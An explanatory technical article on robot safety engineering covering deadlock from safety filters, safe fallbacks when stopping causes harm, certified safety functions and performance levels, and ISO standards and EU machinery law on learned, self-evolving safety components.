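A robot can have a permitted action in every cycle and still never finish its task, a condition engineers call deadlock. Hsu and colleagues mention the "freezing robot" problem from early research on robots moving among people, and prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge onto a highway.

A safety filter can cause deadlock by itself. Suppose the goal is behind the column over the laptop, and the policy always commands the hand straight towards it, at a speed of $k$ times the remaining distance. At the edge of the column, the filter removes the part of the command that points inwards and leaves the part along the edge. If the goal is a distance $d$ behind the column's centre and the hand is at an angle $\theta$ from the line through both, the remaining speed is

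$$k\,d\,\sin\theta,$$

directed away from that line. The hand therefore stops only when it is exactly on the line. If $k$ is 1 per second, $d$ is 40 cm and the column has a radius of 20 cm, a hand 1 cm off the line slides away at 2 cm/s and eventually gets around.

In front of a flat barrier, the hand can still move sideways, and it moves towards the point opposite the goal at a speed of $k$ times its distance from that point. It settles there from either side, and a small nudge doesn't free it. A U-shaped region traps the hand in a similar way.

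The planner can detect deadlock by checking whether the distance to the goal has fallen by, say, 1 cm in the last two seconds. Speed is a worse test because a stuck robot may swing back and forth. The robot can then follow the boundary of the forbidden region in one direction until it is closer to the goal than when it got stuck. Alternatively, a motion planner can treat the region as an obstacle and compute a new path, which is slower but more reliable. If an object blocks every path, a task planner can add a step to move it, as Chen and colleagues' planner does. Two robots that keep giving way to each other need a rule about who goes first, or waiting times of random length.

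When the constraints block every route, the planner should report failure or ask for help. It should not loosen a hard constraint after a set time, because a constraint that protects a laptop, for example, would then stop protecting it once the robot had waited long enough.

### When stopping causes harm

Standing still prevents collisions in a static room, but elsewhere a stop can cause the injury that it should prevent.

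| Situation | Possible effect of cutting the power | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| An arm holds a hot pan | The gripper opens, or the pan stays above someone | Put the pan down in a prepared place, then stop |
| An arm presses a hand against a table | The brakes lock and keep the hand trapped | Back away, or let the person push the arm off |
| A humanoid is walking | It falls | Keep balancing, sit or kneel, then cut the power |

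No single fallback suits all three. An arm that goes limp frees a trapped hand but drops a hot pan, so the software has to update the fallback as the task changes. The Machinery Regulation requires that a machine not drop or throw any piece it holds, and that nothing prevent it from stopping after a stop command. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 robot standards add a "normal stop" that brings a robot to rest without unintentionally releasing its load.

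Falling is the hardest case. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Michele Silva, a functional safety engineer, told the newspaper that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor releases about 700 J when it falls. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but the hypothetical hand contact in the discussion of force limits allowed just 0.15 J. In a simple model with all the mass at that height, a robot leaning by 1° when its motors fail passes 30° about 1.2 seconds later, and a walking robot would have less time.

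David Reger, the founder of Neura Robotics, said that the company's 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, and otherwise collapses onto itself. This probably requires some working joints, so it may help less after a complete loss of power. Dexmate avoids the problem with a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. Humanoid makers told the newspaper that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, but few of these robots work close to people yet.

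Brandt argues in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that any robot heavier than 30 kg is a physical hazard if it falls, and that a power cut, a defect or a software error can cause a fall. His point is physically sound, although he is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells conventional arms and so has a commercial reason to stress it.

### Certified functions beneath the learned layers

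All these responses depend on software that may fail. Industrial robots therefore have certified safety functions, which run on separate hardware and have a defined trigger and result. In one such function, a safety controller calculates the hand's speed from the joint sensors and cuts the motor power to stop the arm if the speed exceeds 250 mm/s. This requires no camera or knowledge of the task. Other functions monitor position and contact force in the same way. Another monitors the stop and applies the brakes if the arm does not slow down enough.

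The hardware is usually redundant, so that a single fault does not disable the safety function. For example, two channels each measure the speed, and the controller stops the arm if they disagree. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. PL d allows between 0.1 and 1 dangerous failure per million hours, and PL e allows a tenth of that. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act, but someone gets hurt only if they need the function before anybody notices the failure. At the upper limit of PL d, 1,000 robots running continuously could have nearly nine such failures a year. Brandt notes that reaching PL e requires redundancy, fault-tolerant designs, certified components and a monitored development process.

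The previous robot standards required PL d for nearly all safety functions. ISO 10218-2:2025 gives each function its own default, which a designer may change after a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions lists these three as mandatory:

| Safety function | Required result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | PL c |
| Protective stop | Hazardous functions under the control of the protective devices cease | PL d |
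| Reduced speed | Speed stays at or below a set value of at most 250 mm/s | PL d |

Learned limits should be somewhat stricter than the certified ones. If a learned filter holds the arm to 200 mm/s and the certified function acts at 250 mm/s, the arm normally slows smoothly. If both limits were 250 mm/s, every slight overshoot would trigger an abrupt stop, which could spill the cup.

### A separate safety computer

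NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, announced in June 2026, combines an AI processor and a safety computer in one module. NVIDIA says the safety computer has its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs, and is physically isolated from the main processor. The company calls it "SIL 3 capable". SIL 3 is a safety integrity level in IEC 61508, with about the same failure limits as PL e. One version of the software also runs the AI and the safety functions in separate virtual machines, so that a crash in one should not stop the other.

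"Capable" describes a component, so a robot maker still has to show that the complete function, from sensor to brake, reaches the required level. NVIDIA says the software is available for early access and that Agility is building the platform into the system that detects people around its humanoid, Digit.

Isolation protects the safety functions from a crash or an overloaded processor, but it does not make a learned person detector more accurate. If the detector mistakes a crouching worker for a box, an isolated computer will still act on the mistake.

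### The standards for arms and for balancing robots

ISO published both parts of ISO 10218:2025 in February 2025. In June 2026, the catalogue entry for Part 1, with content from ISO, showed no amendments or corrections. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the EU's list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. If a manufacturer follows a listed standard, its robot is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

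However, the list belongs to the old Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. The decision repeals the list on the same day, so the presumption lasts less than five months unless the Commission also lists the standards under the new regulation.

ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that has to balance. According to MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, the proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots and the one for service robots does not address industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO listed it as a committee draft under review in June 2026. ZDNet Korea reports that the project won approval in May 2025, involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries and aims for publication around May 2028. The draft covers only workplaces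 that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to humanoids in homes. It also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal.

### Self-evolving safety components in EU law

Under the Machinery Regulation, software alone can be a safety component, but only if its failure endangers people. A filter that keeps the arm away from a hand could therefore qualify, but one that only keeps water off a laptop probably would not. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* explains that the rule also covers such systems when they are part of a machine.

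The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The IoT M2M Council's example is an algorithm that continuously updates itself. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, reads the term more broadly and includes behaviour that a system learned in training and no longer changes. Most learned constraints in this field come from models whose parameters stay fixed during use, so whether they need independent assessment depends on which reading applies. Until a court or an official guideline settles the question, a manufacturer would be wise to plan for the broader reading.

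The regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system from causing actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems in such machines must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. A learned filter in this role would therefore need to log the commands it changed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Under it, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the list of categories that need independent assessment.

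Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the interval a two-year limbo and objects that standards can't create protections that the law does not guarantee. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* argues that the protection has only moved to another law. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to the same date, so machinery will fall behind them only if the Commission is late. Workers will still wait longer than under the original timetable, which had all the AI Act's rules in force by August 2027.

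### Can a learned constraint be a certified safety function?

Some engineers want learned constraints only to add caution above a certified layer. Performance levels mainly measure random hardware faults, while a neural network's errors are systematic and recur on similar images. Redundancy doesn't help if both channels run the same network. Testing alone is also impractical. To show with 95% confidence that a function has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a manufacturer needs three million hours of operation without such a failure. That would take 1,000 robots about four months of continuous operation, and the manufacturer would have to start again after retraining the network.

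Those who support using AI in safety functions point out that some protection is impossible without learning. A certified speed limit can't distinguish a hand from a box, and no fixed rule covers every object that water can damage. IBF Solutions describes the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 as the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI. EU law also implies that such functions can pass an assessment, since it specifies who must carry it out.

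How a learned constraint can be enforced and certified depends on its form. When Qiu and colleagues' method learns a clearance of 20 cm, an engineer can review, freeze and enforce that number like any handwritten limit. Certifying it is realistic if a certified sensor can measure the distance. A network that predicts from an image whether a cup is about to spill is much harder to certify, and for now it should only be used to make the robot more cautious. Person detection will probably be the first exception, because a robot without a fence must locate people before it can slow down for them.

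The cautious approach also has a weakness, because it assumes that intervening is always safer. A learned constraint that triggers a stop by mistake can leave someone's hand trapped under a robot arm or make a humanoid freeze mid-step. Even if the constraint needs no certificate, engineers have to verify that the robot can execute the fallback safely from any state where the constraint might trigger it.
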